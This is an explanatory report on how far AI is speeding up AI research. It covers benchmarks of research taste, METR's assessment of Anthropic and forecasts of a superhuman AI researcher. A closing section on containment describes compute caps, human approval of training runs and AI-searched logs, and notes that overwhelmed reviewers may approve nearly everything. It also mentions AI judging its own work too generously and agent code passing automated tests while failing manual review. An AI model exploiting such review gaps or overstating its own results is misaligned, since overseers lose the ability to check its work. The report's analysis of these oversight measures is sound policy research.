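Data problems may instead slow AI progress less over time, because better learning methods would need fewer examples and thousands of copies of an AI could practise a new technique at once. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. It notes that companies have been training on data close to the limit of human expertise for some time. It argues that if progress in those areas hasn't slowed, going beyond that limit may not slow it much either. That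 evidence comes largely from programming and mathematics, where AI can check its own work, so it may not apply to choosing research directions.

One reader of Forethought's article objected that good research judgement has to keep up with the field, and that an AI that needs a vast number of examples may always be learning from outdated ones. In that case, self-sustaining acceleration might not begin until AI can learn from experience about as efficiently as people do.

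## Which parts of AI research still depend on people?

An AI with poor research judgement can still do much of a research project. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model learns more from a few hard maths problems than from many easy ones. Someone has to choose that question, design an experiment, write the code, run it, judge whether the result is real, and decide whether to use the finding in training the company's next model. By late 2026, AI did most of the coding and a growing share of the experiment design, but people still made most of the decisions about which questions to study, which results to trust and which methods to use in new models.

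### How far does AI do each step?

Writing code has changed the most. According to Anthropic's 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 but about as good by the time of the report.

AI is much better at some kinds of technical work than others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finished tasks without help between August and October. They succeeded 79% of the time when watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models. The unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours,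 and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Better AI may not explain the entire rise, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

AI can also design experiments well when someone has set a clear goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same small training program and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

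In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results from 0%, the weak model's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

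AI is less reliable at judging results. In the tests by Owen and Bye and by the Princeton group, AI systems mistook random variation for progress or reviewed their own work too generously.

People also control the first and last steps of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says its staff still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company now has what it calls an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

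### Amdahl's law

A rule from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much the remaining human work could hold back the rest:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the original working time that AI can't speed up, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. If h is one half, the project can at most double in speed, even if AI does the rest instantly.

| Share that AI can't speed up | Rest is 10 times as fast | Rest is 100 times as fast | Rest is instant |
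|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 25% | 3.1 times | 3.9 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |

The small share of research that still depends on people matters more as AI gets faster. If people had to do a tenth of the work at their usual pace, ten years' worth of research would still take at least a year.

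At Anthropic, Claude already produces code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck. The company now also has Claude check every proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website, but missed the rest.

Amdahl's law gives the speedup for a fixed mix of work, but researchers can change the mix by choosing projects that need more of what AI does well. For example, they can try ten versions of an idea instead of arguing about which one to try.

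### What does eight times as much code mean?

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much more productive a researcher becomes by producing eight times as much code. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with coding, and that a line of code is as useful as before. In the simplest version of his model, research output is the square root of the product of code and other work, so the researcher becomes about 2.8 times as productive.

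Kwa then asked what would happen if coding and other work were closer complements or closer substitutes. The table works through three cases, each of which produces eight times as much code:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

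With an elasticity of 0.5, researchers spend more of their time on other work when coding gets faster, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding 23 times as fast. With an elasticity of 2, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The gain in productivity is almost the same in both cases.

If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, as in the strict form of Amdahl's law, Anthropic's engineers could at most have doubled their code output. An eightfold rise means either that they can make good use of extra code without much extra thinking, or that much of the new code isn't very useful.

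Some evidence suggests that new code is less useful. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Claude writes 1.8 times as many lines for the same purpose, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold, and Kwa's simplest formula gives a 2.1-fold productivity gain. One of his colleagues suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code and only a 1.6-fold productivity gain.

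Kwa's own central estimate of the gain in research labour is about 2.5 times. Research as a whole would speed up less, because experiments also need chips. In Greenblatt's formula, with compute fixed, multiplying research labour by 1.6 to 2.5 makes software progress only 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast.

### Can AI choose good experiments?

If AI writes the code, a researcher's main contribution is deciding which experiments are worth running and what their results mean, a skill called research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill on eight new problems, such as choosing training data for a language model.

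In each attempt, the tested AI proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 GPU-hours. They compared each AI with the best human attempt.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, equivalent to matching that expert's result in about 17 of the 40 GPU-hours. The size of this advantage is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months. Their final scores had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

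The experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a different kind of judgement, assessing research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and could then change their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researcher felt confident.

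Other researchers would agree with the preferred proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing, and almost all the models were within two standard deviations of 50%.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. The human figure of 77% is also less impressive than it looks, because it applies to cases that Baig and colleagues selected partly for someone's strong opinion. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time.

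### Why do the two tests disagree?

One likely reason is that the AI gets feedback in TasteVal. If it has a bad idea, it sees a poor score and can try something else. In TASTE, it has to judge a proposal before anyone has run an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much feedback matters by hiding the scoring method on four of their problems. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54. The human experts had been able to see the scoring method, and four problems are too few for a statistically reliable result. Still, the drop suggests that AI judgement depends heavily on a clear measure of success.

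The tests also use different standards. TasteVal measures whether an experiment worked, while TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong. An AI that disagreed because it noticed something they missed would lose points.

TasteVal also gives the AI a problem to work on, whereas TASTE tests whether it can judge which proposal is worth pursuing. An AI could be excellent at improving a training method but bad at judging which safety problems matter. Even so, Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

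In a test described in Anthropic's report, researchers found 129 moments in real projects when a person had made a poor decision, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the project ended, judged the answers. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion was better than the person's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's was better 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, chosen because the person had made a good decision, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. This suggests that AI is useful as a second opinion but not yet good enough to make these decisions alone.

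These results suggest that people matter most where feedback is slow. A bad learning rate may waste an hour, while a bad research programme may take up a year before anyone knows it was bad.

### How much would the remaining human work slow the feedback loop?

Jaffe and Sherburn used their results to update Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration. On TasteVal, efficiency doubles with every 4.6 ECI points, so each extra point makes experiments roughly 15% more productive. The original condition included only the extra research that AI could do with each unit of its own computing power, not this effect on experiments.

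If AI ran all the research, adding this effect would make the loop self-sustaining across most of the range of assumptions Cunningham and colleagues considered. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range. It would not sustain itself at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

So even if people do only a small part of the research, their involvement could prevent acceleration from sustaining itself. But the calculation is a simple extrapolation from small problems with clear scores, and progress on larger, vaguer problems may be slower.

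### The case for "lossy" self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects friction to greatly weaken the feedback loop. He says recursive self-improvement requires that models can keep producing better models, that each improvement leads to a larger one, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency as it continues. He thinks AI will become central to its own development but that these conditions won't hold, so progress would look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

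One of Lambert's reasons is that AI is best at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test. A company has to improve many things at once, and a change that helps with maths may make the model worse at writing. Lambert thinks the best researchers stand out because they make many ideas work together. This is difficult. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they tested, they got only about a third of the expected gain.

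Lambert also draws on the "complexity brake," Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. Lambert quotes a passage that supports this with the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900 and has fallen since.

Patents are a weak guide to AI research, because patent counts don't show how important the inventions were. The complexity brake is already part of Jones's equation, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The brake is a good reason to expect a low return to research, but it doesn't show that the return is too low for acceleration. Lambert's point about combining improvements adds more, because it suggests that the hardest part of the work is also the part AI does least well.

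### Does delegated work lead to faster progress?

In September 2026, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI performs. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The share of work at the highest level of automation was still 0%.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, responded in a note posted under the name aisnakeoil. He warned against treating delegated tasks as evidence of an intelligence explosion. He thinks people conflate delegating a task, automating it, automating the whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement, and an intelligence explosion.

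A researcher might delegate a literature review to an AI but still have to correct it. If the AI's work no longer needs correcting, the task is automated, but someone may still have to decide what to do with the review. Even if AI runs the whole project, a company that completes ten times as many projects may not improve its models ten times as fast.

Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster. It is unclear whether users are much better off. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify clearly, while people do what he calls interstitial tasks, the necessary work between those tasks that is hard to describe.

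He also fears that researchers who all use similar models will have similar ideas. Each could then produce more while the field progressed more slowly.

Software companies may be a poor comparison, because a team that writes code faster still has to find out what its customers want, while AI developers have clearer ways to measure improvement. But outsiders can't easily check how much delegation has sped up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The companies report that people still choose the goals and connect the pieces of work, which fits Narayanan's point about interstitial tasks.

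### Easy improvements and new ideas

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's apple-picking model of AI research (2026) distinguishes refining known methods from finding new ones. As Jaffe and Sherburn describe the model, self-sustaining acceleration depends on whether AI can come up with new ideas without people.

Suppose an orchard's lower branches hold enough apples to keep human pickers busy for five years. Machines that pick ten times as fast would clear them in six months. If the machines couldn't reach the higher branches, people would have to pick those, and the harvest would fall back to roughly its old pace. Someone who watched only the first six months might wrongly expect the harvest to keep accelerating.

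Jaffe and Sherburn looked for new ideas in 540 of the final solutions that AI models produced. They counted a solution as invented if at least one important component did not exist in the published literature. None of the solutions qualified, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The better solutions usually combined published methods, and some changed one of them substantially.

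However, the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their solutions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. Forty GPU-hours may be too little for anyone to develop a new idea, or these problems may not need one. The results therefore show that AI can do well without inventing anything, but they are weak evidence that people would keep an advantage in longer projects.

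### Will AI take over the remaining steps?

Those who expect a faster takeoff reply that companies will try to automate whichever step is slowing them down. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and other organisations. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI would first help people work faster, then handle parts of a project while people chose the direction, and finally run whole projects.

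In interviews held in August and September 2025, one professor predicted that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means." Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of what most of them believe.

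Anthropic similarly argues that AI may develop research taste, just as AI systems learned to explain jokes after once struggling to do so. It also thinks that ideas as important as the transformer are rare, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks, and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Even if Claude never learned to choose good questions, people could spend nearly all their time choosing them and direct far more research than before.

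The rapid gains on TasteVal support this reply, at least for designing experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn added their trend to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the estimated chance that better research taste alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. But they had to assume that AI would get better at choosing problems as quickly as it gets better at designing experiments, and the TASTE results give little support for that assumption.

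OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how long people could remain a bottleneck. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents could not finish without help fell from 77% to 54%. At that rate, that share would halve about every 14 months and reach 5% in late 2030. If people's share of research time fell in the same way, research could by then run up to 20 times as fast, according to Amdahl's law.

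That could happen sooner if better AI speeds up its own improvement. It could also take much longer, because the last tasks to be automated are probably the hardest, and these figures don't cover deciding what to study.

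## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI could make research much faster long before it takes over those last steps. The best evidence that it already does comes from Anthropic, where METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying internal records and interviewing staff. Most earlier evidence was people's estimates of their own productivity, which have often been inaccurate.

### Earlier evidence

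In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly chose whether experienced open-source programmers could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers thought it had made them about 20% faster (METR, 2025). When METR had an AI agent attempt some of the tasks alone, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review.

METR called the trial a snapshot, and the models it tested are now long out of date, but the warning about self-reports still applies. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of Anthropic's staff was weak evidence, partly because it was small and its questions were hard to answer accurately.

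Companies' use of AI is easier to measure, but it doesn't show how much faster their models improve. According to OpenAI's July 2026 figure, for example, the share of research compute that went to internal coding by AI rose 100-fold in six months. If so, it must have started at 1% or less, because a share can't exceed 100%. The rise shows that OpenAI found coding agents worth running on a much larger scale, but the chips running those agents couldn't run experiments at the same time.

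Revenue has a similar weakness. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, growth in the total speeds up even if neither company's growth does.

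### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees and holding about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw data on training compute, staff numbers and AI use, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models. They also saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model.

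They didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between improving capabilities and safety.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

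Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help other companies go faster (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Outsiders can therefore examine the argument from benchmarks but have to trust METR about much of the rest.

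### How much faster is progress?

Most of the team concluded from both the public and the redacted evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have clear goals and results that someone can grade.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025:

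| Estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A figure of 1.9 means Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, but the result also depends on what METR assumes about the spread of difficulty among benchmark tasks. Brinsa notes that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

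METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's progress look smaller by comparison.

Public scores have also risen faster recently. The best models' scores on Epoch AI's index have risen about 1.6 times as fast since GPT-5 as they did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, although that earlier period starts a year before METR's earlier period.

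Anthropic's estimates were similar to METR's. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, but Brinsa reports that the confidential version was less certain. The confidential version's central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already passed its early-warning threshold.

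### Why METR credits AI with most of the gain

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI had since become the main cause. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

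The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. But staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

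The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not the share of the research AI did. If progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of that increase on a logarithmic scale, AI alone made progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. People still directed the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early "signs of life".

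*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is one of METR's most important findings about delay, and one of the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

### Did extra research compute do much of the work?

With training compute ruled out, Anthropic's acceleration may still be partly due to using more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

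He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by K. Researchers then have more ideas to test, so each extra chip becomes more valuable. If chips cost the same however many the company uses, it should keep adding them until research compute has also grown by a factor of K. The combined effect is:

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

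Labour therefore earns 55% of the credit and compute 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR attributed to AI. The multipliers below show what each share would mean if progress as a whole had doubled:

| Cause | METR's estimate | Tadepalli's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI's direct help to researchers | 80%, or 1.74 times | 44%, or 1.36 times |
| Extra research compute | Not separated | 36%, or 1.28 times |
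| Everything else | 20%, or 1.15 times | 20%, or 1.15 times |

The biggest weakness is the assumption about the price of chips. If compute becomes more expensive as Anthropic uses more of it, the company will add less and AI deserves more of the credit. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives two ways AI's share of the combined gain could rise from 55% to 80%. Either the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute, or Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the ideal increase in research compute. Tadepalli finds such a shortfall hard to believe after a full year, because leading companies think constantly about how to allocate their chips.

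His argument also holds only if research compute has grown faster than before. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You finds that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But rapid growth in compute also contributed to the earlier pace of progress, so it can explain an acceleration only if that growth sped up too. The figures include the cost of training models and serving customers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed regular reports on how companies divide their compute. A few years of such data could help settle the question.

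In Tadepalli's account, AI is still the reason Anthropic wanted more research compute. How much of the recent gain required extra chips matters because self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without them. If much of it did, a chip shortage would slow progress more than METR's 80% suggests.

### Other explanations

Some of the gain might come from a single increase in model size, in which case progress would have jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, reportedly belonged to a new class of models larger than its Opus series. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the progress of the public models alone could be explained this way. But the unreleased models kept improving at the faster rate, which makes a lasting change more likely than a single jump.

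If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, a return to normal would look like an acceleration. METR listed this as one reason its estimate might be too high.

Tuning to benchmarks, which can inflate a model's score, is harder to rule out. METR suggested that Anthropic does this less than its competitors, but also noted that models are approaching the maximum score on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were also becoming harder to measure.

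Even accurate scores cover only some kinds of work. Understanding AI, a newsletter, points out that real tasks often depend on other people, have changing goals, and produce results whose quality is debatable. METR's finding could therefore reflect a narrow acceleration in coding, mathematics and other checkable work. That would still matter for a takeoff, because AI research includes a lot of such work, but it would be weaker evidence about how soon AI could choose research directions.

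### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks the result is more dramatic than a doubling sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the overall pace to the productivity of researchers:

1. Progress comes from training compute and better software. If only software sped up, it had to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times.
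2. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and compute for experiments stays on its old path, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, researchers need an even larger boost to keep up the new pace, perhaps about 10 times.

This is close to the 12-fold gain staff reported, but both figures are so uncertain that the agreement is weak support. The second step also conflicts with Tadepalli's account. If research compute grew as fast as labour, a 2- to 3-fold gain in labour could be enough for software to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. That would be close to the 2.5-fold gain Thomas Kwa estimated from Anthropic's code output.

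Cotra then considers a feedback loop in which better AI speeds researchers up further, and they produce still better AI. A simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next one. That assumption might fail because, as she argues in her third step, AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at twice its old pace.

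The assumption makes an enormous difference. Suppose progress now runs at exactly twice its old pace:

| What happens next | Progress in one year, in years at the old pace | Progress in two years |
|---|---|---|
| The pace stays the same | 2 | 4 |
| The pace doubles every year | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| The pace doubles every six months | 4.3 | 22 |

METR's 1.9 is an average for the period since October 2025, so it can't show which row is right. If software accounts for half of progress, a 1.7-fold overall gain from AI means that AI makes software improve about 2.4 times as fast. A loop with a strength of about 0.6, too weak to sustain itself, would eventually produce this speedup, but a stronger loop in its early stages could produce it too. Cunningham and colleagues calculated a similar strength, 0.56, from public data. Naam's lower estimate would imply that software improves at most 1.25 times as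 fast.

### How forecasters responded

METR's result surprised many forecasters. Participants in METR's 2025 pilot survey, described in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, gave an 8 to 20% chance that the pace of AI progress would triple by 2029. A tripling at Anthropic is now at the top of the range that METR would find unsurprising, though one company's pace is not the same as the whole field's. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

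In April 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought forward its predicted dates for an automated coder, an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, reported little further change.

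METR's assessment was the biggest reason for a much larger revision in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI researchers good enough that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

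They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing productivity gain from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's main model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

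Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's data from the same short period, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If AI's direct contribution was 1.36-fold, as Tadepalli calculates, the main model would need much less adjustment.

The February date also deserves caution. In the August version of the model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was below 4%, even on the most aggressive settings. Keeping only the runs that match the speed-up therefore selects unusual versions of a model that had just predicted poorly. The forecast moved later when the group also required the runs to show an AI contribution of only 1.2-fold in May.

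### Which bottlenecks look weaker?

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) says he now expects the full automation of AI research much sooner, but has become only moderately more confident that it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

A moderate rise in AI capability seems to have made researchers much more productive. This most clearly weakens the view that better AI adds little to research before it can do everything. The evidence also counts against an imminent plateau, since Anthropic's models kept improving quickly on checkable tasks for a year. It is still unclear whether the current architecture can acquire good research judgement.

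The finding is harder to interpret for experiments. Davidson argues that researchers have already doubled the pace through extra labour without a shortage of compute holding them back, and that this rules out the strongest bottleneck theories. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, for example, no amount of extra labour could make software improve more than twice as fast, but Cotra estimates a speedup of 2.5 to 3 times. This argument works only if research compute stayed close to its earlier trend. If Anthropic expanded it as Tadepalli suggests, the acceleration could have happened even with a strict bottleneck.

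Davidson also thinks that a shortage of experiments could still slow progress later, which he had always considered more likely. An elasticity of 0.83 would allow software progress to become up to 32 times as fast, so a two- or threefold gain is little evidence about whether such a limit exists. The evidence also doesn't show what would happen if the best new methods needed ever larger training runs, because companies' training compute was still growing. METR found no bottleneck in the coming year, which is some reassurance on this point, but that finding doesn't cover the period after companies can no longer afford such growth.

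The physical limits on chips and electricity are unchanged, and the published findings provide little evidence about work for which training data is scarce. Human judgement may matter more as other work gets faster. Barlark quotes an Anthropic researcher who described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

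## Can containment delay self-improvement on purpose?

The obstacles described so far would slow AI research whether or not anyone wanted them to. Containment is a delay that people choose.

In the older form of containment, a dangerous AI would run on a computer with no internet connection, and only a few people could communicate with it. This might protect the world from that system, but an AI is useful only if its work gets out, and confining one system does nothing about a similar one at another company. Delaying a takeoff requires limiting the research itself. People could restrict its computing power, the decisions AI may make, the spread of models and methods, or the pace of the whole field.

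### Compute for research

A regulator could cap the compute that a company uses for experiments and for running AI researchers, without limiting the compute it uses to serve customers. In Greenblatt's formula, halving the compute for experiments makes software improve 27% more slowly if research labour stays the same. If AI did nearly all the research and the company also had to halve the number of AI researchers, software would improve half as fast. Tadepalli estimates that extra research compute brought over a third of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which suggests that such a cap would matter.

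Governments could enforce a cap because few companies make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Satellite images and electricity use give a good idea of how much computing power a site has, but not of what the chips are doing. The same chips can be used to serve customers and run experiments on the same day. An inspector would therefore need the company's records of its computing jobs, or monitoring equipment inside the data centre. Even with accurate records, some work would be hard to classify. For example, training a model on tasks from a paying customer is both product development and research.

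### Decisions reserved for people

A company could let AI write code and run experiments but require a person to approve each large training run and any change to how the next model learns. People already make most of these decisions because AI is not yet good enough at them. The rule would delay self-improvement only once AI could make these decisions well and the company still required a person's approval.

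Suppose a new model takes four months to develop and people then spend a month reviewing it. The review slows progress by 20%. If AI later cuts development to one month, the same review halves the pace. A review of fixed length therefore slows progress much more during a takeoff than it does now. Each generation would also take at least a month, so progress could not keep accelerating through shorter generations.

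Only the company can enforce such a rule from day to day, but outsiders could check its records. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a planned "eyes on everything" state for when AI greatly accelerates research. The company would log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that conflicts with its published principles.

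An auditor can tell from logs that someone approved a training run, but not whether that person understood it. Claude already writes code faster than Anthropic's staff can review it, and people with thousands of changes to approve may approve nearly all of them.

### The spread of models and methods

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, retrain it and use it for research, and the developer can't take the weights back. Companies can keep weights private and protect them from theft, and governments can restrict exports of chips or, in principle, of models. Outside experts can test a company's security by trying to break in.

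Methods are harder to contain because researchers remember them when they change jobs. Anthropic tried to contain some of its own methods by redacting METR's assessment to avoid speeding up other developers.

Withholding a model from the public slows self-improvement less than it may seem to, because the company can still use the model for its own research. Its feedback loop can therefore continue while rivals and the public wait for access. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, but it was not slowing development broadly.

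### What would make a company slow down?

The leading companies have written policies on how much AI has to contribute to research before they take extra precautions. The table compares Anthropic's current thresholds with those OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025.

| Policy | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers for at most five times the cost, or the company observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation | Ambitious security research, full logging of AI development, alignment assessments, tougher tests of safeguards, and risk reports with outside review |
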